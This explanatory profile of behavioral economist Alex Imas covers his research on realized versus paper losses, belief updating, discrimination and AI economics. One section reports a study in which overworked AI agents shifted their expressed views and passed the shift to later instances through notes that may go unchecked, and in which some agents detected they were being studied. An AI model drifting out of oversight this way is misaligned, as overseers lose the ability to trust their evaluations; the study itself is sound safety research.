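# Alex Imas: from behavioral economics to the economics of AI

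## Training and the experiments on risk, loss and generosity

Alex Imas is a behavioral economist and a professor at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. In May 2026 he also became Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of abilities.) Before studying AI, he made his reputation with about a decade of experiments on how people take risks, react to losses and treat one another.

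Imas comes from Bender, Moldova, according to his official biography at Chicago Booth, and earned a BA in economics from Northwestern University in 2007. Much of his early interest was in physiology. He worked in a psychophysiology lab, which studies how mental states show up in the body, and helped found a startup before graduate school. That work led to three patents for using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to confirm a person's identity, gauge attitudes in real time, and monitor attentiveness and productivity. Imas told van den Akker (2023) that he was applying to medical school when he heard a radio interview, he thinks with the behavioral economist Richard Thaler, and applied to an economics PhD program instead. He later co-wrote a book with Thaler.

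Imas received his PhD from the University of California, San Diego, in 2014. His advisor was the behavioral economist Uri Gneezy, according to Pacific Standard's *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30*. By then Imas had moved to Carnegie Mellon University. His curriculum vitae (Imas 2020) lists a postdoctoral fellowship there from 2013 and an assistant professorship from 2014 to 2020, with a visiting year at Chicago Booth during that time. He joined Booth permanently in 2020.

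### Reference points, loss aversion and mental accounts

Behavioral economics is the study of how people's psychology makes their economic choices differ from those of a perfectly rational chooser. In the textbook model, a rational chooser judges a gamble by its effect on total wealth. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

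A coin toss that wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = $5 on average, and a person with decent savings has little reason to refuse it. But if losses count double, the toss feels like 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45, and the same person turns it down. The prize would have to exceed $200 before the bet looked attractive.

Thaler added the idea of mental accounting, in which people sort money and outcomes into separate accounts that they open, judge and close one by one. An account can be a night at the casino or a single stock. These accounts help set the reference point. Someone who is $100 down and doesn't yet consider the evening finished may see the next toss very differently from someone who has just sat down.

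### The realization effect

When Imas began studying how people behave after losing money, the evidence conflicted. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) cites four studies in which people took more risk after a loss and three in which they took less. Theory could explain either result. In prospect theory, each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before, which makes people who are already behind more willing to gamble. A rival argument held that a second loss hurts more when it comes soon after a first.

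In *The Realization Effect* (2016), Imas proposed that the earlier studies had mixed two kinds of loss. A loss is realized when money moves from one account to another. Until then it is a paper loss, like a fall in the price of a stock that its owner has not sold. Imas predicted that people would take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one.

In the first of four experiments, participants received cash that they could invest over four rounds, up to $2.00 a round. Each round they bet on a die roll, with a one-in-six chance that their lucky number would come up and pay seven times the stake. Otherwise they lost the stake. A dollar invested returned about $1.17 on average, so a person indifferent to risk would have invested the maximum every time. After the third round, half of the participants settled up, and those who had lost money handed that amount back to the experimenter.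 The other half only learned their balance. Then everybody played a fourth round.

The key comparison is among people who had lost all three bets. Between rounds three and four, those with a paper loss raised their stakes by 23 cents on average, while those who had handed over the cash cut theirs by 15 cents. The 38-cent gap is large relative to the $2.00 maximum and statistically significant (p < 0.01), but it is based on just over fifty people. A second experiment, run online with an electronic transfer instead of cash, found the same pattern. The paper won prizes two years before it appeared in print. In *Society for Judgment and Decision Making Presents Carnegie Mellon's Alex Imas* (Rea, 2014), Imas's colleague George Loewenstein said that with the paper "a lot of disparate findings suddenly fall into place."

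The coin toss from above shows why closing a mental account might do this. A player who is $100 down on paper has an open account and judges the next toss together with that loss. Winning $110 would erase the loss and leave a $10 gain. Because losses count double, the win is worth 2 × 100 + 10 = 210. Losing another $100 is worth −200. The average is +5, so the player bets. Once the player pays the $100, the account closes and the reference point moves to the remaining cash. The toss is worth −45 again, so the player declines it.

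That arithmetic follows the model that Merkle and colleagues built to extend the result. Imas's own model uses cumulative prospect theory, a later form of prospect theory in which people also overweight small probabilities. It adds an assumption about bracketing, meaning whether a person treats the old loss and the new bet as one decision or two. The two models agree on losses but differ on gains. In the model of Merkle and colleagues, a paper gain cushions a later loss. A player who is $100 up and loses $100 has only lost the house's money, so the loss does not count double and the toss is again worth +5. In Imas's model, a paper gain could make people more cautious.

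### Replications, and where the effect fades

Merkle and colleagues reran the first experiment in Mannheim with 203 participants, €8 in an envelope and a maximum stake of €2.00, then repeated it with two other lotteries. The replication was not wholly independent, since Weber was also working with Imas on another paper by the end of 2020. The table shows the average change in stakes from round three to round four among people who were behind, in dollars for the original experiment and euros for the others.

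| Experiment | Chance of winning, and payout | After a paper loss | After a realized loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas, first experiment | 1 in 6, 7 times the stake | +0.23 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| Merkle and colleagues, replication | 1 in 6, 7 times the stake | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Merkle and colleagues, symmetric lottery | 1 in 2, 2.33 times the stake | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Merkle and colleagues, frequent small wins | 5 in 6, 1.4 times the stake | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

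The replication found a gap in the same direction as the original, but it was less than half the size and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The gap was smaller mainly because the students in Mannheim with paper losses barely changed their bets instead of chasing their losses. Participants who had realized their losses grew more cautious in both countries. Pooling the two samples gives a significant gap of 24 cents, but that figure depends partly on the original result, and first estimates tend to be too high. In one large replication project in experimental economics, the average effect was 66% of its original size. The distinction between paper and realized outcomes looks real, but its effect is probably closer in size to the replication's estimate than to Imas's.

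The results for gains supported the theory more strongly, or at least the cushion version of it. Among the 71 Mannheim participants who were ahead after three rounds, those who had not yet received their winnings bet 22 cents more in the fourth round than those who had (p = 0.03). Merkle and colleagues then analyzed gains in Imas's own data, which nobody had done before, and found a gap of 55 cents among 24 people. Of twelve participants whose winnings were small enough that they could have bet some of their own money too, eleven bet no more than they had won.

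If closing an account reset people's reference point, those who had just paid for their losses should have bet about as much as they did in round one, but they bet 22 cents less (p = 0.02). Some of the caution after a realized loss seems to come from the loss itself, which a new reference point cannot explain.

The last two rows of the table show where the effect weakens. The original lottery has positive skew, meaning a small chance of a big win, so even a player who has lost three times can recover everything with one lucky roll. Players have less hope of recovering their losses when the lottery offers an even chance of a modest win. The effect was also smaller, and Merkle and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero in either of the other lotteries. Most investments resemble these lotteries more than the die game. Merkle and colleagues replicated Imas's online experiment when they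 copied it exactly, but a modest change in how they described the last round could reverse what people did after settling up.

The cleanest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Fully Closed*, in which Meyer and Pagel (2022) studied investors whose mutual funds had forced them to sell. Because these investors did not choose to sell, the results can't be explained by differences between people who choose to sell at a loss and people who don't. On average, investors put 83% of the money back into the market after a gain and 40% after a loss. The evidence from casino records is more mixed. In *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2020) found that gamblers took less risk on later visits after comparatively large losses, but that small losses had no effect.

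Imas later asked whether the effect could help people who gamble too much. For *A Clean Slate*, Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024) recruited people online who had gambled in the past year and used a standard questionnaire to sort them into 227 without gambling problems, 239 at risk and 223 with gambling problems. Each participant started with an imaginary $10 and placed nine bets, staking between 10% and 90% of the balance on a lottery with a one-in-three chance of paying 2.5 times the stake. After the sixth bet, when everyone was behind, half of them cashed out by clicking to withdraw their remaining money from one mock gambling site and deposit it at another. The rest saw their balance and kept playing.

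Among people without gambling problems, cashing out lowered the next bet by about 6.9 percentage points of the balance relative to playing on (p = 0.022). The estimated effect was 1.9 points for the at-risk group and 5.5 points for people with gambling problems, and neither was significant. The 5.5-point estimate is close to 6.9 but less precise, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test found no significant difference between the groups. The results are therefore weak evidence that realization works only on people without gambling problems.

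The answers to their follow-up questions support the theory less. Cashing out helped people remember their losses. About 64% of those who cashed out recalled their loss correctly, compared with 38% of those who played on, but better recall did not go with significantly smaller increases in betting. The researchers also asked participants to group the nine bets into sessions. Of the 356 who had cashed out, 112 placed the break exactly where the theory does, after the sixth bet, but they behaved no differently from the others. Either people cannot report their mental accounts, or the accounts do not fully explain their betting. The money was also imaginary, which may have weakened all the effects.

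### Plans, and what people do instead

Imas's 2016 work included a hypothetical planning stage, but a much larger study later examined more fully whether people who chase paper losses intend to do so. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, including Imas and Weber, 2025) compared what people intend to do after gains and losses with what they then do.

Their field data cover 187,521 traders at an online brokerage between June 2013 and August 2015. The traders mostly made short-term, heavily leveraged bets on currencies, with a median holding time of 3.6 hours. The records are unusual because the brokerage required anyone opening a position to state a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically. Traders could change both limits later, and the brokerage logged every change, so the record of each trade includes the original plan and any departures from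 it.

Of the traders, 46% usually planned to get out after a small loss and hold on for a larger gain, a strategy Heimer and colleagues call "loss-exit". Another 32% usually planned the reverse, and 22% left the two limits at the default setting of equal distances. Once prices moved, traders with a paper loss most often pushed the loss limit further away, while those with a paper gain most often closed the position by hand before it reached the target. Counting leverage, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points wider than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points wider than its gain limit. Simulated returns from the original plans had a slight positive skew (0.3), but the traders' actual returns had a strong negative skew (−3.29), with many small gains and occasional heavy losses.

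Experiments with 2,621 participants removed two possible reasons for the traders' changes of mind, that they had learned something about the currency or that they overrated their own skill. In the main experiment, each round offered a 50-cent bet on a fair coin toss, so there was nothing to learn and no skill to overrate. Some people faced a single toss, some a long series that they could leave at any time, and some had to set binding gain and loss limits before they started. More than 80% of the plans were loss-exit, 7% were the opposite, and the average gain limit was over three times the loss limit. People who played without binding limits instead quit more readily after winning than after losing.

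Participants were also more willing to start a series than to accept the single toss, although every toss was identical. Skew explains this as well. A plan to toss up to five times and quit at the first loss loses 50 cents half of the time and wins $2.50 one time in 32. The average is still zero, but the small chance of a larger win appeals to people who overweight small probabilities, as a lottery ticket does. Losing the first toss puts the $2.50 out of reach and leaves a choice between accepting a certain loss and tossing again to get back to even. Prospect theory predicts that people will toss again. The length of the series matters. Merkle and colleagues saw no chasing in their four-round symmetric lottery, and Zhang and colleagues, citing the study with Heimer, put the minimum for fair gambles at 27 rounds.

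Some participants evidently knew this about themselves, because more people agreed to play when their limits were binding. But just as many agreed to play in another treatment, where they set limits they could later ignore, and most then broke those limits. This finding is uncomfortable for brokers and regulators because most real stop-loss orders can be revised, and a limit that does not bind can draw people into risks they would otherwise have refused.

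### Choosing the harder contract, and working for charity

An earlier paper had found a similar desire for self-discipline at work. An employer can promise a worker a $20 bonus for reaching a target, or pay the $20 at the start and take it back if the worker falls short. The payoffs are identical, but under the second arrangement, called a loss contract, missing the target feels like losing money. Loss aversion implies that people should work harder under the loss contract, but also that they should prefer not to sign it because they foresee how the loss would feel.

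Imas, Sadoff and Samek (2017), in *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?*, tested both predictions by measuring performance and preferences under matched gain and loss contracts. People worked harder under the loss contract, as predicted, but they also preferred it to the gain contract, contrary to the second prediction. In the working-paper version, Imas and colleagues report suggestive evidence that people anticipate their loss aversion and choose the loss contract as a commitment device to make themselves perform. The evidence is only suggestive because a liking for cash in hand could produce the same choice. If the commitment reading is right, employers would not need to pay workers extra to accept loss contracts, contrary to what the standard model implies.

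The other strand of Imas's early work concerns social preferences, meaning that people care about what others get as well as their own payoff. (These preferences can be unkind. Imas later studied superiority-seeking, which means wanting a thing more because others want it and cannot have it.) In *Working for the "Warm Glow"* (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2014), Imas had people do a task that took effort, either for their own pay or for a donation to charity, at low or high rates. At low rates, they worked harder for the charity than for themselves. Higher rates made them work harder for themselves but not for the charity, and the difference disappeared.

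The flat response suggests that participants were motivated mainly by what economists call warm glow, the enjoyment of giving itself. Someone who cared about how much the charity received would work more when each bit of effort earned it more money. Someone who mainly enjoys giving is satisfied by a small donation and gains little from a bigger one. Participants also seemed to know that they were motivated this way. When they could choose whom to work for, they picked the charity at low rates and themselves at high ones. An employer with only pennies to offer would therefore get more effort by giving them to charity, while one with a large bonus to pay would do better to give it to the workers.

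## Beliefs, discrimination and the book with Richard Thaler

In his early experiments, Imas mostly studied how people feel about outcomes, such as a loss or a donation. Around the time he joined Chicago Booth in 2020, he increasingly studied what people believe and how their beliefs go wrong. He was an associate professor by 2023, when he won a Sloan Research Fellowship, a $75,000 award for early-career researchers. Thaler, who had known him since Imas was in graduate school, nominated him. Imas told Chicago Booth that the award was a huge honor for someone "much more on the psychology side of things" than most economists. On July 1, 2025, he became the Roger L. and Rachel M. Goetz Professor of Behavioral Science and Economics, according to UChicago News' *Twenty-six UChicago faculty members receive named, distinguished service professorships in July 2025* (2025).

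### When people overreact and when they underreact

Economists judge beliefs against Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. The price of a good asset rises 70% of the time and the price of a bad one 30% of the time. If the price rises, the chance that the asset is good is 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 70%. Someone who moves from 50% to only 60% has underreacted, and someone who jumps to 80% has overreacted.

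Laboratory experiments usually find underreaction, while surveys of investors and professional forecasters more often find overreaction. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) traces much of this difference to complexity. A typical laboratory task has two possible states of the world, like the good and bad assets above. A young technology company could become a giant, collapse or end up anywhere in between, and an investor can't keep all these possibilities in mind.

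In their model, people form a belief in two stages. They first simplify the problem by concentrating on the state that best fits the news, which after a price rise is the best possible asset. This exaggerates the news, as if they had counted the same evidence 1 + θ times, where θ measures how much attention distorts the picture. They then process this simplified picture imprecisely, which pulls their answer toward treating every state as equally likely. Their final belief puts weight λ on the first-stage answer and 1 − λ on equal probabilities. A perfect Bayesian has θ = 0 and λ = 1. Ba and colleagues estimated θ = 0.85 and λ = 0.70 from their experiments.

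With a stronger signal, the two stages can produce underreaction or overreaction, depending on the number of assets. Suppose the good asset rises 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, so that the correct belief after a rise is 90%. Counting the rise 1.85 times lifts this to 98%. The drift toward 50% then brings it down to 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 50 = 84%, which is an underreaction because it is below 90%. Now add three assets that rise 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The correct belief in the best asset after a rise falls to 36%. The first stage lifts it to 47%, and the drift, now toward 20%, brings it down to 39%, which is an overreaction because it is still above 36%.

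Ba and colleagues tested the model on 3,856 people recruited online. Participants learned how many red and blue balls each of several bags contained. A computer then picked a bag at random and drew one ball, and participants stated how likely the ball was to have come from each bag. They could earn $10 if their answer to a randomly chosen question came within 3% of the correct one. Participants underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, as in earlier studies. Most overreacted when there were three, and overreaction was greatest with eleven.

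The researchers also tested the attention stage directly. Participants looked overwhelmingly at the bag that best matched the ball, and they overreacted more when the researchers restricted their attention. When the researchers removed the cue that made the best match stand out, participants underreacted even with five bags.

The second stage helps explain why some participants who started with 70–30 odds became less confident in the likelier bag after seeing a ball that favored it. If the evidence is right 60% of the time, the correct belief rises from 70% to 78%. But someone who gives 30% of the weight to a vague sense that the odds are fifty-fifty ends up at 69%, below the starting point. Nearly 30% of responses to expected news went the wrong way, almost three times the rate for other news.

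These experiments show that complexity can turn underreaction into overreaction. It is harder to know how much of investors' overreaction complexity explains, since markets differ from bags of balls in many other ways. Ba and colleagues came a little closer to real markets with an experiment on financial products. The direction of people's mistakes depended on whether they saw a simple option or a more complex product with the same information.

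How people react also depends on the strength of the evidence. Even with two bags, people overreacted when the ball pointed to the right bag only 51% of the time. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes the same pattern, which imprecise processing can explain without appealing to attention. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) propose a broader account in which people misjudge the strength of evidence because they notice only some features of a problem. People who neglect one feature overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but those who neglect several may overreact to both.

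### News about things people own

Ownership also affects how people learn. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2019) gave participants money to buy three of six imaginary goods with the same starting price. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising in price in any round, and participants had to work out these chances over 15 rounds. They had no information when they bought, so the goods they owned were no better or worse on average than the others.

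The correct answer depends only on the number of rises and falls, not on their order or on who owns the good. A Bayesian with no initial view who sees u rises and d falls should put the chance of another rise at (u + 1) / (u + d + 2). After seven rises and three falls, that is 8/12, or 67%. Participants' estimates were close to this for goods they did not own. For their own goods, they gave too much weight to recent price changes, becoming too optimistic after rises and too pessimistic after falls. Wishful thinking can't explain this, because it would have made owners more optimistic even after bad news.

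Hartzmark and colleagues suspected that owners were paying more attention to their own goods. When the researchers asked participants in another treatment only about goods they did not own, the participants overreacted to news about those goods too.

The same mechanism affects prices. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a gap called the endowment effect. The researchers gave participants one of two portable phone chargers and showed them real Amazon ratings of both. Good ratings roughly doubled the gap and bad ratings eliminated it, according to Chicago Booth's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own*. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, stock owners extrapolated from past market returns about twice as much as non-owners. This evidence is weaker because people who choose to buy stocks may already think differently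 about the market.

Extra attention made beliefs worse here, whereas too little attention was the problem in the bag experiments. The two results are compatible if owners focus on the latest price and neglect the longer record. Hartzmark and colleagues expect attention to help when it leads people to think deliberately instead of using a rule of thumb, and Imas's study of professional investors offers some evidence for that.

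### Professional investors who buy well and sell badly

*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio, Imas and colleagues, 2021) studies experienced investors who manage large sums. This matters because economists have often dismissed laboratory biases as the mistakes of inexperienced people playing for small sums. The data cover 783 institutional portfolios, worth $573 million on average, and 4.4 million trades between 2000 and 2016. The managers mostly invested for large clients such as pension funds, and on average they beat their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year.

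The researchers compared each trade with a random alternative the manager could have made that day. For a purchase, the alternative was to buy more of a randomly chosen stock already in the portfolio. For a sale, it was to sell a different, randomly chosen holding instead. This is a fairer test of selling than comparing the sold stock with the market, because a manager who needs cash has to sell something, and everything in the portfolio may be a good investment.

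The stocks that managers bought beat the random alternative by nearly 1.2 percentage points over the following year. Their sales did about 0.8 percentage points worse than random selling, though this gap emerged only over time and was indistinguishable from zero after one month. For comparison, active mutual funds charge about 0.2% to 0.5% a year in fees.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues argue that managers focus their attention on buying and use a rule of thumb to sell. One manager told them that selling was "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea." The managers sold their best and worst recent performers at rates more than 50% higher than stocks with middling returns, but showed no similar pattern when buying. Among the extreme performers, they tended to sell positions they had never built up much, and those sales accounted for much of the loss. The loss reached almost 180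 basis points when a manager relied most heavily on this rule, but sales did no worse than random ones when the same manager relied on it least.

The best evidence for the attention explanation comes from days when companies announce their earnings, because the announcements force managers to think about stocks they already hold. Sales on those days did more than 150 basis points better than sales on other days and beat random selling. Announcements also bring new information, which could explain the better sales. But if new information alone made managers trade better, one might expect their purchases to improve on those days too, and there was no detectable improvement.

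The data came from Inalytics, where one of the researchers, Rick Di Mascio, worked. The company sells analyses of portfolio managers' decisions, so it had a commercial interest in showing that such analyses can find costly mistakes. The result still held after several changes to the method, including comparisons with stocks of similar size, value and past returns. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper as its lead article in 2023.

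### Discrimination from mistaken beliefs

Mistaken beliefs can do more harm when they are about other people. Economists usually divide discrimination into two types. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes a group and will give up some profit to avoid hiring its members. In statistical discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but judges an individual using beliefs about the group's average. Imas and his co-authors argue that this second type combines two different things, because the beliefs may be accurate or wrong. When they are wrong, it is called inaccurate statistical discrimination.

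Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, used changes in bias over time to tell these sources apart. In a field experiment on a large online platform where users rate one another's posts, they assigned posts to accounts that differed in gender and prior ratings. Among accounts with no record, users rated women's posts significantly lower than men's. After a run of good evaluations, users favored the women's posts.

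Bohren and colleagues infer that mistaken beliefs caused the bias. A simple dislike of women should not become a preference for women with good records. Accurate beliefs do not easily explain the reversal either. If women's posts were worse on average, a good record would make that average matter less, but a woman with the same record as a man would at most be rated equally. The reversal makes more sense if some users underestimate women and others know it. If a woman earns the same ratings as a man despite a more skeptical audience, her posts are probably better, and users who take this into account will rate her higher.

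However, the inference depends on the model. For instance, users might want to encourage women who have succeeded, which could produce the same reversal without any mistaken belief.

The distinction matters because researchers can easily mistake a wrong belief for dislike. Suppose workers in two groups each produce $100 an hour, but an employer believes those in one group produce $90 and pays them accordingly. A researcher who measures output finds no difference between the groups, assumes the employer knows this, and attributes the $10 pay gap to prejudice. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed the economics literature on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs, though this doesn't show how common such beliefs are.

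The researchers suggest separating the three sources by asking people what they believe about each group, or by giving them accurate information and seeing whether they change their decisions. In their experiment, accurate information reduced the discrimination that came from mistaken beliefs. It would do little about discrimination that comes from dislike, so a policy aimed at the wrong source could easily fail.

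Imas later worked with Bohren and the economist Peter Hull on systemic discrimination, in which unequal treatment at one stage causes inequality at another. One of their field experiments showed how racial discrimination against inexperienced workers denies them the experience that later employers reward. Another showed how recommendation letters worded differently for men and women can put women at a disadvantage in science and engineering hiring, even if the reader treats everyone alike.

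### Rechecking the anomalies

Imas's best-known collaboration at Chicago was with Thaler, who won the 2017 Nobel Prize in economics. The two also taught a PhD course together. Thaler had written the "Anomalies" columns for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, each about behavior that was hard to explain with standard economic theory. The columns became the core of his 1992 book, *The Winner's Curse*. In 2025 Thaler and Imas published a new version, subtitled *Behavioral Economics Anomalies Then and Now*. Penguin describes it as a fully updated edition.

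The title refers to a problem in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field worth $100 million, and their estimates of its value range from $70 million to $130 million. If each bids what it thinks the field is worth, the most optimistic company wins with a bid of $130 million and loses $30 million. Rational bidders would foresee this and bid less than their estimates, but real bidders often don't.

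Other anomalies concern fairness and cooperation. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and a second person accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In public goods games, people contribute to a common pool even when they would earn more by keeping their money and letting others pay.

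In a 2026 conversation with his colleague Devin Pope at Chicago Booth, Imas said that he and Thaler wanted to show where the field had gone since the columns and to test whether the original results were robust. They reran the original experiments with the original instructions, which they put in an online appendix so that readers could repeat the experiments. According to Imas, basically all the anomalies held up, including the winner's curse, impatience about rewards over time, rejections in the ultimatum game and cooperation in public goods games.

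Imas said that diminishing sensitivity to losses, the idea in prospect theory that each further dollar lost hurts less, was "not super robust," as other researchers had already found. That weakens one of the standard explanations for chasing losses, but the realization effect can arise without diminishing sensitivity.

Pope objected that the past fifty years had also produced plenty of bad behavioral economics. Imas agreed that the book's sample was selective. Thaler had chosen results that seemed solid and important when he wrote the columns, so the book leaves out the weaker studies of the 1980s. A high success rate among these anomalies is therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole.

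Thaler and Imas also left out some finance anomalies that have since disappeared, such as the January effect, a tendency for stocks to do unusually well in January. Imas thinks the original findings were correct for their time, and that once an anomaly is published, investors trade on it until it disappears. That is plausible, but a statistical accident would disappear too, so the disappearance alone can't show that the original findings were right.

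Imas went further and said that behavioral economics had avoided a replication crisis. Researchers often repeat an earlier experiment as the control condition for a new one, so replication is part of their ordinary work. This probably weeds out some false results, but it is less good at correcting exaggerated ones. A repeated experiment can work well enough to build on and still show a much smaller effect, as the Mannheim replication of the realization effect did.

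Imas was harsher about the field's influence. Behavioral economists now work in almost every type of department and publish in the leading journals, but he said standard undergraduate textbooks contain "zero behavioral economics" and called this a complete failure. Pope replied that prominent economists in other fields now use behavioral ideas, and Imas partly conceded the point.

Imas said the livelier dispute is now among behavioral economists. Some want to keep the standard model and add as little as possible, such as a single parameter for impatience. Others want to start with how people perceive a problem and focus much less on their preferences. Imas places himself somewhere in between. His work on beliefs, for example, begins with what people notice but still measures their mistakes against Bayes' rule.

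## How Imas began writing about AI

Imas thinks he came to AI "kind of late." In *Alex Imas* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2026), an episode of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, he said his interest began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At first he doubted that it would change the economy much, because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. He changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that worked through a question step by step before answering. He began to think of AI as "potentially an industrial revolution-scale event, if not more," he said in a New York Times article, which the Oman Observer also ran as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026).

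Academic publishing was too slow for the new subject. A paper typically took Imas seven or eight years, and he estimated that about 80% of the work went into defending the idea against future referees. Around the end of 2025 he started a newsletter, *Ghosts of Electricity*. The name comes from a Bob Dylan song, and Imas likes it because language models learn from the writing of people who may be long dead. The newsletter's front page lists eight posts between January 16 and March 23, 2026, five of them co-written, on subjects such as productivity, AI adoption and jobs. Several of his posts are early versions of academic papers.

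The newsletter quickly made him better known than his experiments had. *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley recommended him to investors in March 2026 as a source on AI and employment. In May the journalist Derek Thompson introduced him as the "most in-demand economist on the issue of AI and jobs" in The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026). By then Imas was moving to Google DeepMind. The drawback of publishing in a newsletter is that readers see the arguments before any referee does, and some of the best criticism of his essays is in the comments.

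### Experiments on AI agents

In some of his early AI research, Imas used the methhe had used to study people. With Sanjog Misra and Kevin Li, he studied AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, as they negotiated over a car. The agents ran on identical software, and every buyer and seller had the same preferences, but the deals varied more than when people negotiated for themselves. The researchers linked the variation to how people had written the agents' instructions. Imas attributes this to people falling back on norms such as splitting the difference, which the agents followed only when told to. Fradkin objected that specialized bargaining agents would soon make the wording matter much less. Imas agreed, and said the study was meant to show that the problem can exist so that designers could avoid it.

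Imas, Hall and Nguyen ran a second experiment, reported in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (February 2026), to test whether an agent's work could change the political views it expresses. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

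Half of the agents had light work, and the manager accepted it quickly and gave clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the manager's tone, whether low performers might be "shut down and replaced," and how the team divided its pay. In one version, a coin toss decided who got more. They tested all 32 combinations, then asked each agent to rate political statements from 1 to 7.

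Agents that had done the grinding work expressed less faith in the system. Their agreement that society needs radical restructuring changed most. Sonnet also became more favorable to redistribution and labor unions, but the other two models did not. Unfair pay, a rude manager and the threat of replacement made little difference. That is odd if the agents were simply imitating exploited workers, since those are standard grievances too.

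The shift was small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, or between a tenth and a third of a point. Imas and colleagues argue that it is larger than it looks, because for Sonnet it reached 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as a medium to large effect. But a standard deviation measures how much the answers vary, so if a model gives nearly the same answers in every session, even a tiny change will be large when measured in standard deviations. The raw shift is a better guide to how different the agents had become.

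An agent normally forgets a session when it ends, so any change in its views should disappear, but many agents now keep notes for later sessions. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a note to a future instance of themselves, then gave the notes to new agents with light work. The new agents' views shifted in the same direction if the note came from an agent that had done grinding work. The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described the working conditions. The shift through notes is probably the most useful finding, because companies may not check the notes that agents write for one another, and the shift matters even if the agents have no real attitudes.

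Imas and colleagues do not claim that they do. Their explanation is that a frustrating task leads the model to adopt a persona, like the people in its training data who complain about such work. The experiment changed only the text given to the models, not the models themselves, and Imas told Benzell and Fradkin that the effect would probably be very easy to undo. Some agents' writing also showed that they had detected they were in a study, which might have affected their answers. The agents only answered questions and wrote short opinion pieces. Nobody tested whether they would work less hard or treat an insurance claim differently, which a company using them would want to know.

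The researchers still draw a lesson for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers usually test a model before releasing it, but an agent that keeps notes can change afterwards. The researchers therefore call for work on "continual realignment," meaning repeated checks on what agents have experienced and what they pass on. Their evidence justifies this work but does not show that overworked agents are dangerous.

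### Could AI shrink the economy?

Imas was more worried about what AI would do to human workers. "My first reaction was to be very scared," he told Lichtenberg, and he worked through the economics partly to find out whether he should be scared. An early post, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, examined the popular fear that if machines do all the work and nobody earns wages, nobody will buy what the machines make.

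The essay begins by illustrating demand collapse with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. The workers spend everything they earn, while each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all move to coconuts and may be better off, because fish are cheaper. But when machines take over the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The owners still want only 200 items between them, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

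In Imas's model, output depends on the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Suppose the labor share is 60%, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents. On average, people then spend 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 62 cents of each extra dollar. If they also spend 38 regardless of income, and firms produce only what people buy, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

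Now AI cuts the labor share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Most income goes to owners, so average spending falls to 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. People already have most of what they want, so lower prices raise the fixed part of spending only from 38 to 40. Output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52, although the economy could produce more than ever.

With the same numbers, output in this example falls once the labor share drops below about 57%, only three percentage points under where it started, so wages don't have to vanish. The alarming result comes mainly from two other assumptions, that people buy only slightly more when goods get cheaper and that the owners' savings don't flow back into the economy.

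Imas drops the assumption about savings later in the essay. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall and firms borrow the money to invest, which replaces the lost spending. In his example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. If interest rates could not fall far enough for that, output would drop to about 37.

His answer to the question in the title is "Probably not." For the answer to be yes, wages would have to disappear quickly, the rich would have to run out of things to want, investment would have to stall and governments would have to do nothing, all at the same time. Imas especially doubts that the rich would run out of things to want, since people keep finding new things to buy. He does think weaker demand could slow growth, and that many people could be much worse off even while the economy grows.

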